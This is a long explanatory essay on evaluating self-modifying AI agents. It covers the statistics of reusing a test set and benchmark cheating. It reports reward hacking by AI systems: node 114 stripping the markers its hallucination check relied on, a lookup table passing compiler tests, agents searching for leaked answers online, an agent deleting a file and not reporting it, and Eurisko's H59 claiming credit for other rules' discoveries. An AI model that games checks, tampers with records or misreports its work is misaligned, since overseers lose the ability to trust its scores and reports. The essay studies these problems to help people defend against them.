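Best of K, the top-scorer rule described earlier, made 75 false promotions but ended with systems as good as those of REUSE. The difference of 0.02 points is far smaller than its standard error of 0.25. Best of K modestly exaggerated its gain, reporting about 7.5 points when the true gain was 7.0. Its worst single promotion lowered true accuracy by 0.89 points, which later improvements could easily make up for. With 10,000 examples in the evaluation set, Best of K still made 71 false promotions, but its optimism gap fell to 0.15 points and the two rules tied at 7.19.

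The false promotions hardly mattered in this experiment for someone who wants only a good final classifier, but they matter more to someone who wants to know which edits helped. REUSE can also certify progress from the evaluation set alone. By comparing the final system directly with the original, it guaranteed an average gain of 3.1 points with 2,000 examples. That is less than half the true gain, but the guarantee held in all 30 runs.

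REUSE also succeeded partly because it had 20,000 development examples, more than developers of coding agents usually have to spare. It used them to build up a draft, and it queried the evaluation set only with drafts that had done well on them, rather than sending eight candidates to the test in every round. Testing one draft at a time sets K to 1 in the formula, which raises the first threshold from 0.0008 to about 0.006. In ten later runs with the same settings, REUSE queried the evaluation set only about four times per run. A variant that sent a candidate to the test in every round made 30 promotions over 30 runs, compared with 97 for the standard version.

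To check what the final test added, Sun and colleagues weakened the development stage by using 500 examples and a looser screen. There were six false promotions across ten runs without the test, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.56 points, and none with it. Final performance again did not differ significantly.

False promotions may do more harm in coding agents than in this experiment. Classifying rows of a table takes little compute, so large test sets are practical. At the same success rate, a score from 50 tasks has a standard error more than six times as large as one from 2,000 examples. Most edits in this experiment changed a setting or two, whereas an edit to an agent's harness can do much more damage, for instance by breaking the tool the agent needs to edit files. The rough estimates of the optimism gap for HarnessCompass and AHE were also several times as large as the 0.43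 points here.

### Weaker guarantees and fresh data

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposed a less demanding rule that limits the chance of error for each candidate separately. The method, Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and counts only the tasks on which the two versions get different results. Each win for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. PACE promotes the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

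Eight straight wins are enough for a candidate to pass. Twelve wins and four losses leave the stake at about 8.1, so a candidate with that record passes only if its wins came early enough for the stake to reach 20 along the way. Unlike a fixed test, PACE can check the result after every task and stop early without invalidating the guarantee.

A limit of 5% per candidate still allows an average of ten false promotions in a run that tests 200 useless candidates. The proof also assumes that earlier results on the test tasks did not shape the candidate, and ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reusing those tasks to experiment. In Sun and colleagues' runs, the PACE-style rule did far better than its worst case, with only four false promotions across all 30 runs and up to 1,600 candidates tested per run. This was presumably because many candidates were clearly worse than the current version or identical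 to it.

ZayxShawn's experiments showed more harm from careless promotion than the forest classifier did. In them, small Qwen2.5 models answered school mathematics problems while another model edited their instructions. A greedy rule promoted any edit that raised the score on 40 reused questions, and 120 separate questions measured the true effect. In one set of runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction so that removing it was the one large improvement available. PACE made only that change. The greedy rule made three or more changes per run, of which 30–42% were false promotions. With the mid-sized model, both rules ended with the same accuracy. With the largest, PACE gained 74 points on average and the greedy rule gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

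When no real improvement was available, the greedy rule still accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points as a result. The largest lost nothing, although the audit classed all its edits as false, so those edits probably had little or no effect. PACE accepted almost no edits, but its caution can make it miss some of the available improvement when gains are small. In a run with a true gain of 18 points available, PACE achieved 14 and the greedy rule all 18. These results come from small models with three to five runs per setting, and 120 questions are too few to label small effects reliably.

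The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids the problem of reuse by testing each finished candidate on fresh data. Like REUSE, it divides an error limit for the whole run among its tests. One schedule that Wu and colleagues use gives the kth test a significance level of 0.05/[k(k+1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The search can receive full scores because the next test will use new data.

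Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained three versions with different learning rates, chose the one with the best development score, and compared it with its predecessor on 25,000 new random draws from a pool of images. In the first round, only the candidate was correct on 3,941 draws and only its predecessor was correct on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but the corresponding counts on the new draws were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it. In a final check on separate images, its advantage was only 0.04 points.

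The benefit of such strict control varied considerably in the simulations. In one simulated search over the settings of a numerical integration program, promoting candidates after a quick check on eight tasks led to at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine had none in 2,000 runs and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but needed nearly nine times as many evaluations. With a stricter accuracy requirement, however, the quick check also made no false promotions and reached the same final success rate as the Statistical Gödel Machine.

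Wu and colleagues also compared their run-level limit with separate 5% tests in four synthetic settings. With separate tests, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs had a false promotion, compared with at most 0.20% under the limit. But almost all the errors the limit prevented were promotions of edits that had no effect, and it missed enough useful edits that final performance was lower in every setting. A developer who can undo bad edits might reasonably prefer the looser, separate tests and measure the final system on fresh tasks.

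### Why reuse often does less harm than it could

Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, with less overfitting than worst-case theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test sets, we would expect the later gains to shrink on new images. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the lower scores to slightly harder images.

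Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, describe a similar result from Roelofs and colleagues, who examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could see their scores on one test set throughout, while a separate set decided the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One explanation is that competing models make very similar predictions, so thousands of entries amount to far fewer distinct attempts.

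Bertran and colleagues suggest another explanation, that successful methods have short descriptions. They had Claude-based agents develop models for eight machine learning tasks over as many as several hundred rounds, scoring each round on the same validation set. For all eight tasks, validation scores stayed close to scores on untouched data. The researchers then condensed each improved method into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave this description to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. Agents told only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

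The explanation relies on the same kind of counting as REUSE. If the validation set can influence the final model only by selecting one of N possible messages, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no model's score is wrong by more than

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of validation examples. The error grows very slowly with N. In one of Bertran and colleagues' settings, with 50 yes-or-no answers and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible messages. With 5,000 examples, this widens the margin of error only from 2.4 points for the first model to 4.7 for the seventh.

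Self-modifying coding agents are less well protected from overfitting. With 50 tasks instead of 5,000 examples, the margin would grow from 4.7 to 47 points, making the guarantee practically useless. Many of these agents also see much more than a score. Bertran and colleagues tested an extreme case in which agents could read the validation examples and were instructed to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. A loop that reads logs of failed tasks falls somewhere between seeing only a score and this extreme case, and we cannot tell from results on ordinary benchmark reuse how much it will overfit.

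A held-out test of the final agent avoids most of these problems if the developers choose the agent before they see the result. If they test three equally good agents on 450 held-out tasks and report the best, selection alone can add about two percentage points to a score near 60%.

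## Reward hacking and evaluation gaming

Held-out tasks guard against luck and against edits that help only on the search tasks. They give no protection if the agent can look up their answers or change how evaluators count its successes. Both are forms of reward hacking, in which the score rises but the agent gets no better at what the score was meant to measure.

A score can mislead in several ways, and each calls for a different check:

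- Overfitting. The edits suit the tasks used in the search, like the earlier example of a hint about one software library. The agent breaks no rule.
- Finding a leaked answer. During the test, the agent comes across a published solution and copies it. (With contamination, the answer is already in the base model's weights.)
- Altering the measurement. The agent changes the grading program, the tests or the records that the grading relies on.
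- Acting differently in tests. The agent recognises an evaluation and works harder or behaves better than it does in ordinary use.

Evaluators can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Problem | What to change | What to keep the same | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The tasks | The grader and the agent's access to information | The gain shrinks on new tasks |
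| Leaked answer | What the agent can look up | The tasks and the grader | The score falls on the same tasks |
| Altered measurement | The grader, using a clean copy that the agent cannot reach | The agent's finished work | The two graders disagree |
| Acting differently in tests | The cues that give away a test | The task itself | The agent's behaviour changes |

A held-out set from the same benchmark detects overfitting but usually misses the other problems, because its tasks have the same leaks, grader and signs of being a test. Blocking access to information can also remove help the agent was allowed to use, so evaluators who see a lower score still need to read the logs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this log reading by planting loopholes in tasks, so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one.

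### Overfitting counted as hacking

Published rates of reward hacking often include plain overfitting. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, an agent edited each program for 100 steps, guided by a public score. The researchers counted an attempt as hacking if the public score improved and a private score did not, which can also result from overfitting. By this measure, they found hacking in 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms.

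*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, later reprinted the paper alongside a larger study, and its details show how broad this definition is. For the 43 kernel tasks, the public score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the private score was the training speed of a complete model that used the kernel. An edit can exploit the public test, for instance by making the kernel work for only a few sizes of input. But the "hacking" label also covers real speedups that barely affect the complete model. If an operation takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by half a percent, which timing noise can easily hide. For the ten algorithm tasks, the public score used a small set of test cases and the private score used all of them, so "hacking" there means overfitting. Despite the paper's title, the agents rewrote kernels and algorithms, not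 their own code.

Longer searches can make the problem worse. The share of kernel tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

The experiments used three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) and five agent designs. The designs were really one agent with five settings for self-review, in which the model rereads the history of its edits and scores and looks for signs of hacking. Without self-review, the three models' rates ranged from 70.5% to 84.0% on kernels and from 33.3% to 55.7% on algorithms. The averages for the five settings were as follows:

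| When the model reviews its own work | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps would help with kernels when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Reviewing every new best score gave the lowest hacking rate on kernels but the highest on algorithms. On this evidence, developers can't rely on self-review to prevent hacking.

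In the larger study, agents built 30 complete programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the features in realistic ways. On a database task, for example, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts that handled different kinds of query could not work together. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the difference between visible and hidden test results came from unfinished engineering like this.

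In one of the rare exploits, an agent on a task that called for a C compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table containing the correct output for each visible test program. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had already found a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected the lookup table because only the visible score counted.

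Visible and hidden scores can also differ without any gaming. Zhao and colleagues ran their compiler tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and with a different set of tests. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests but 83.3% on the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Nobody had optimised it for the visible tests, which didn't check for this.

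### Leaked answers

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, discovered a leak when one of its models improved suspiciously fast. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that a training run of the Laguna M.1 model gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend. The new score, about 64%, would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones. Other benchmarks showed no such jump.

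SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects, each restored to its state before a particular repair. The test environments still contained the projects' later history, including the repairs, and the agent searched it for the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information that the evaluators did not intend it to have and it would lack in the realistic setting. A held-out set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks would have shown the same false gain, because those tasks had the same leak. Adams and colleagues also found this problem in other benchmarks of the same type.

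Removing the later history was easy, but agents still looked for the original project on GitHub, the site where most such projects are public. When Poolside restricted access to GitHub, agents tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and published software packages. Not all of these attempts succeeded. Adams and colleagues found similar searches by other companies' models, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks do not come directly from public projects.

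Adams and colleagues conclude that repairing benchmarks alone cannot close these leaks, because many tasks need the internet and looking things up is part of a programmer's job. In one case, an agent found a program for a similar problem on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it directly. The researchers do not dismiss this as cheating, because adapting the solution to a related problem is a central engineering skill. Explicitly telling agents not to copy existing solutions reduced cheating in early tests but did not eliminate it. The instruction also makes it fair to penalise copying, since the task now rules it out.

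The Laguna run changed the model's weights, but a change to a harness could have the same effect. If an agent gives itself a better web search tool, its score may rise on any benchmark whose answers are online. The tool may also be useful in real work, so evaluators would have to run both versions of the agent without access to the answers to learn how much of the gain is real.

### When the system can edit its own records

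Most agents can tamper with a measurement only by going outside their task. A self-modifying system, however, has permission to edit its own code, which may include the code that records its behavior. If it does, evaluators who use those records are relying on code that the system can change.

Zhang and colleagues encountered reward hacking when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in its base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long and full of earlier tool calls, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text instead of using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although no test had run.

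The search ran for 150 rounds and scored each agent on how well it avoided these hallucinations in three SWE-bench tasks. The score worked as follows:

1. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its harness wrote special markers into the log.
2. A checking function looked for the markers in the model's own plain text. Finding them there meant that the model had imitated a tool call.
3. The agent could earn up to one point on each task for avoiding such imitations. Once there were none, it could earn up to one more for using a tool in every call to the model.
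4. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

The agent that Zhang and colleagues label node 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. The checking function then found no markers in the model's text and reported no hallucinations, although the underlying problem remained.

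Node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, and did not cheat, but a rule that promotes the top scorer would have chosen node 114 instead. The first edits leading to node 96 improved the records of tool use, which made invented tool calls easier to detect. Later edits tried remedies such as deleting a call from the text when no tool had run. This doesn't stop the base model from inventing calls, but it can keep the model from later treating an invented result as real.

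The comments in node 114's code describe the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. We cannot tell from the comments whether the model meant to defeat the check, and the search would have rewarded the edit either way. The agents couldn't see the checking functions while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, though they do not give rates. They caught node 114 because the archive preserved every edit for people to read. A log kept by the sandbox that runs the tools, outside the code the agent may edit, would also have exposed the edit.

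Sakana AI developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents the invented test logs as a case of the system hacking its reward function, which suggests that self-modification produced them. According to the paper, however, the logs come from a fault in the base model that appears when its input is very long. The experiment was an attempt to correct that fault, and the reward hacking in it was the removal of the markers. An invented log would not have raised a SWE-bench score, because the benchmark runs its own tests on the finished repair.

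Other systems have behaved in related ways. One of Eurisko's rules gained credit by attaching its name to other rules' discoveries. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer exploited a fault in the program that checked its GPU code. The Self-Taught Optimizer sometimes wrote code that switched off its sandbox.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

People cannot write new tests after every edit, so some developers let the agent maintain its own tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied this with programs that play Atari video games. Over ten rounds, a language model rewrote both the game-playing program and the tests that judged it. The researchers measured the program's real game scores separately and never showed them to the model. For this measurement, they also changed the games slightly, for instance by sometimes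 repeating the previous action.

Seven models each produced a final program for each of five games, making 35 programs. All of them scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 played worse than a program that pressed buttons at random. GPT-5.5's programs scored a perfect 1.00 on their own tests in all five games, although its Pong program scored −21 in the game itself, the lowest possible result.

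A program can pass its own tests without playing any better, even when nothing in the system is trying to cheat. If the program wrongly assumes that the ball always moves in a certain way, and the tests make the same assumption, the program will pass. The tests can also fail to detect an edit that destroys earlier progress. In one run of the game Breakout, the real score climbed to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

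Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any acceptance rule that uses only the evidence the agent can see. If α is the chance of rejecting a harmless edit and β is the chance of accepting a harmful one, then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probability of any observable result after a harmless edit and its probability after a harmful one. The rates at which a rule rejects harmless edits and accepts harmful ones must add up to at least 1 − TV. Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and they pass after 95% of harmless edits and 90% of harmful ones. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 95%. For example, a rule that accepts edits that pass and rejects the rest would reject 5% of the harmless edits and accept 90% of the harmful ones. Better self-written tests would raise TV, so the formula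 does not rule out self-verification in general.

Simple rules for improving the self-written tests did not help much. One rule allowed the model to change its tests only in ways that made them stricter, and another required the program to beat a trivial opponent method. Under each rule, four of the six models tested on Breakout ended with lower real scores than with no rule.

The researchers then added a fixed outside test called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). It compares each candidate with the current version on hidden games and rejects the candidate if it is clearly worse. The model receives only a pass or fail result. All six models did better on Breakout with SEAL than without protection. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5.

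The size of this benefit is uncertain because the methods did not all test the same number of candidates. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers, the average Breakout score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with a rule that could reject candidates based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain came from being able to keep the old version. SEAL also judges candidates on only a sample of games, so it can be wrong. In one run, it accepted a candidate that scored higher than the old version in the hidden games (14.2 against 12.7) but lower when measured separately (13.8 against 17.6). The evidence that high self-assigned scores can be meaningless is much stronger than the evidence for how much an outside test adds.

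Tests written by an AI system can be too strict rather than too lenient. In *Veritas* (2026), coding agents write checking programs before anyone has attempted the task, and these programs err mainly by rejecting correct work. The agents in Guo and colleagues' experiments instead kept revising the tests together with the program that had to pass them.

### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further rates from the same test: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok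 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These percentages do not measure how much a benchmark score is inflated, because Gray Swan counts several kinds of misconduct, including overstepping a boundary to get a task done. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

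The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. Another language model read the logs and flagged attempts to break those rules. It may have missed some, so AISI treats its rates as minimums. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases.

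AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concludes that training methods matter a great deal. The wide range in Gray Swan's results fits that view. NIST warns that cheating may still become a larger threat if more capable models find new ways to do it. AISI and NIST could both be right, since a model might cheat no more often than its predecessor but be harder to catch. Asking the model whether it cheated is also unreliable. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

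Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long search. If 80 candidates each attempt 60 tasks, a cheating rate of 0.8% would produce about 38 cases in 4,800 attempts. A single case usually adds little to a candidate's score. An edit that makes the cheating repeatable, such as a tool that fetches published solutions, is a greater danger because the search will tend to select that candidate and build on it.

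Selecting agents by score does not always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking fell along a lineage of self-modified agents, as measured on GPU kernel tasks that were not used to select them. The search also used separate signals for the agents' work on a task and for choosing between agents, to reduce the benefit of inflated scores. The experiment does not identify which edits caused the decline. Like Zhao and colleagues, it compares a narrow score with performance in a larger system, so part of the decline may reflect better engineering rather than fewer attempts to cheat.

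### Models that recognise tests

An agent that recognises a test is a problem for evaluators only if it then acts differently, because its score would no longer predict what it will do elsewhere.

If recognising a test raises an agent's scores before and after an edit by the same amount, the difference between them is unaffected. But an edit can change how often the agent recognises tests. Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks normally and 60% when it recognises a test, because it then checks its work more carefully. If it recognises half of a benchmark's tasks as tests, it scores 55%. An edit that saves notes about the benchmark's format might lead it to recognise all of them, raising its score to 60% with no improvement in its ordinary work.

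Self-modifying systems are particularly vulnerable to reward hacking because the search evaluates edits only by their test results. It therefore cannot distinguish a real improvement from an edit that helps in tests but has no effect, or does harm, elsewhere.

Evaluators can check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it two matched versions of a task, one with obvious signs of an evaluation and one that resembles ordinary work. A consistent difference in behaviour is good evidence that the signs matter. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they don't, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. Results from actual use avoid that problem, but real work is rarely easy to score, and the old and new versions of the system seldom get the same jobs. I know of no published experiment that measures how much of a self-modifying system's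 gain comes from recognising tests.

### Whether repairing the tests is enough

One could reply that all these cases are repairable faults in particular tests. Evaluators could protect node 114's markers, and Poolside removed the answers from its test environments. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026) turns such repairs into a routine of repeatedly hacking a benchmark and fixing it.

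The reply is largely right for claims about one finished agent. If someone finds a leak, evaluators can close it and rerun the original and final agents, and any gain that survives did not depend on that leak. They need only one sound comparison. The final agent also could not have adapted to a repaired test that the search never used, although its base model may still look for shortcuts on its own, as the models in Poolside's tests did.

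Repairing tests is less convincing as a safeguard when the search continues. Evaluators can repair only the faults they know about, and the search can then look for new faults in each repaired test. Adding more tests does not reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the difference between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. *Veritas* notes that the programs that grade benchmarks have faults even after expensive expert review. Making these programs stricter can also make them reject more correct solutions.

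Even a grader with no faults cannot distinguish a repair the agent worked out from one it copied if it checks only the finished repair, since the two may be identical. Evaluators have to read how the agent produced the repair, and they have to read successful runs as closely as failed ones. A self-modifying system that learns from its failures steadily produces logs of failed tasks, but leaked answers and missing markers turn up in the successful runs.

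## Eurisko, an early program that rewrote its own rules

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University, provides an early example of reward hacking. It edited the rules that guided its own searches. It also won two national wargame tournaments, a test that Lenat had not designed.

Eurisko's rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to try next or judging what the program had found. Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics and stopped producing good results once its discoveries moved beyond the subjects he had written the heuristics for. He therefore made heuristics another subject for Eurisko to explore.

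### Heuristics as editable data

Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explains how the program stored its knowledge. Each concept had a record called a unit, with named slots that held facts, numbers or short pieces of code. The unit for set union, for example, had one slot that listed the classes it belonged to and another, called Worth, that rated its usefulness from 0 to 1000.

A unit's Worth changed with experience. In the wargame, the Worth of energy guns started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to resist them. A separate number, MyWorth, recorded how useful the unit itself had been to the program. The energy gun's MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and learned little.

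Every heuristic was also a unit. In Lenat's first attempts, a heuristic had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and either could hold more than a page of code. Changing such large blocks almost always produced useless rules. Over six years, Lenat divided them into many smaller slots, such as one for a quick relevance test, one for a slower test, one for proposing conjectures and one for adding tasks. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Each piece now had a known purpose, so a small change to it was more likely to make sense.

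Eurisko kept an agenda of tasks, each with a rating and a list of reasons for doing it. It took a highly rated task, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant, and recorded the time spent and the units created. It handled tasks about numbers, spaceships and heuristics in the same way.

For example, one heuristic was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. The heuristic H12 had often succeeded, so Eurisko tried to generalise it by changing an AND to an OR in its quick relevance test. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko tested the new heuristics by following each only some of the time, and eventually kept the one about AND and OR and a variant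 of another.

Lenat's companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, also from 1983, describes a heuristic that successfully edited itself. The rule, R26, created new concepts by moving values from one slot to another, and it tended to use a lot of computer time. When applied to itself, it produced a version that ran only when there was plenty of time left. The new version proved more useful, so its Worth rose while the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually retired the original.

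Most self-edits were less impressive. Lenat's log of a run on 20 March 1981 covers a heuristic called H1, which looks for operations that occasionally give valuable results but usually produce rubbish, and proposes more specialised versions of them. H1's own record fitted this description, so Eurisko tried to specialise H1 by changing slots picked at random, and produced five altered copies. One had a narrower test of relevance, another had only lost two words from its description, and a third differed only in a number in its printing code. In a log from four days later, one new version of H1 differed from the original only in its Worth, which had dropped from 711 to 535. Eurisko then looked for applications of the new versions, but the log lists none. Lenat reports that a surprising fraction of attempts to generalise heuristics produced rules not noticeably different from the originals.

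### H59 and the credit rule

Eurisko recorded which heuristic had created each new unit and used these records to judge its heuristics. According to its code in the log of 20 March, a heuristic called H2 ran after tasks that created new units. It looked up the units' creators and picked out any whose products had repeatedly turned out to be useless. H2 deleted any such creator whose Worth had fallen to 175 or less.

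A heuristic could therefore gain or lose a great deal from the list of creators. H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesised, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat describes being excited but unable at first to understand what the rule was doing so well. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a magazine-style profile based partly on interviews with Lenat, gives a slightly different version, in which the rule searched for the new concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its name in their creator slots.

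Lenat does not give the formula for assigning credit, but his account implies a cycle like this:

1. Another heuristic produces a conjecture, and Eurisko gives it a high worth.
2. H59 adds its name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.
3. The credit rule raises the Worth of the heuristics on that list, including H59.
4. Other things being equal, Eurisko prefers heuristics with a higher Worth, so H59 runs more often and can sign more conjectures.

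The credit rule treated a name on the list as proof that the heuristic had contributed. It also could not count failures against H59, which added its name only to successes. Suppose ten ordinary heuristics each produce two good conjectures in ten attempts. H59 adds its name to the 20 good conjectures and has a perfect record, although Eurisko would have found all 20 without it. Switching H59 off for a while would have exposed the problem, because Eurisko would have kept finding good conjectures.

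A program could do this without understanding cheating. The logs show that the names of heuristics were ordinary text inside editable code. On 20 March, one of Eurisko's random edits changed the code that calculated the Worth of new conjectures, replacing H1's name with that of one of H1's copies. Lenat does not report how H59 arose, but an edit this simple could change which heuristic benefited from a discovery.

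Preventing such tricks was difficult because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. Lenat eventually made a small part of the code, which he called the "meta-level", impossible for Eurisko to edit. He does not say exactly what it contained. To prevent these tricks, it would have had to protect the credit formula and also control what could write to the list of discoverers, since even a correct formula gives the wrong answer when the list is false.

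This repair limited the self-modification Eurisko was meant to demonstrate. The Statistical Gödel Machine has the same limit because it keeps its test and error records out of the system's reach. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, node 114 could still remove the markers its evaluators relied on.

Eurisko wrote one harmful heuristic, a rule that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This one needed no safeguard because it also applied to itself, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first.

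### The 1981 tournament

Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller, gives each player a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. The rules run to more than 100 pages. A ship has about 50 parameters, such as armour, agility and weapons, and a fleet can contain up to 100 ships. Tactics matter little once a battle begins, so the better-designed fleet usually wins.

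Lenat prepared Eurisko for the game by adding, by hand, 146 units that described weapons, kinds of damage and the procedures for fighting a simulated battle. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to what most entrants would bring. The game's designers had built a computer model and concluded from it that about 20 very large ships was the best choice.

Eurisko altered the fleet and ran battles between versions of it, with each battle taking 2 to 30 minutes. After a battle, it compared the winner with the loser and wrote several rules that would have favoured the winning design. It tested these rules on records of earlier battles, or on new fleets built to follow one rule and break another. Its alterations were random at first and later followed the rules that had passed these tests. According to Johnson, it ran about 10,000 battles before the first tournament.

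The resulting fleet had 96 ships. The 75 ships of the main type were slow and heavily armoured and carried many small weapons. A forum post by collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, lists the same numbers and gives the specifications of the main type. According to Lenat, a typical opponent started with 20 ships, and in the first exchange of fire it lost 5 and sank about 15. That left it with 15 ships against Eurisko's 81, and after three more exchanges it had 1 ship against 46.

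The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that normal enemy weapons could not hit it. Eurisko found the idea when a lifeboat in an otherwise terrible fleet survived round after round. Under the 1981 rules, this ship could hold the front line alone while the rest withdrew for repairs, so the fleet could always avoid defeat. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent surrendered without fighting.

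Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before. The victory shows that the fleet was good, since other people wrote the rules and designed the opposing fleets. It is weaker evidence that the program's discoveries were valuable outside the game. Lenat writes that Eurisko found no fundamental principles of fleet design, only "unrealistic loopholes" and lucky interactions between rules. For example, damage to a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore gave a crew of 101 to ships that needed 99, so that the first hit still left enough people.

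Exploiting such a rule was not reward hacking, because the goal was to win the tournament. But the simulator was an unusually good guide to performance because it had the same loopholes as the tournament. A designer of real warships would have no guarantee that a simulator matched real combat this closely.

### What Lenat contributed

By the time of the 1983 paper, Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of computer time on fleet design. After every 12 hours or so, Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. That amounts to about a hundred interventions, or fewer if several machines ran overnight at once. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

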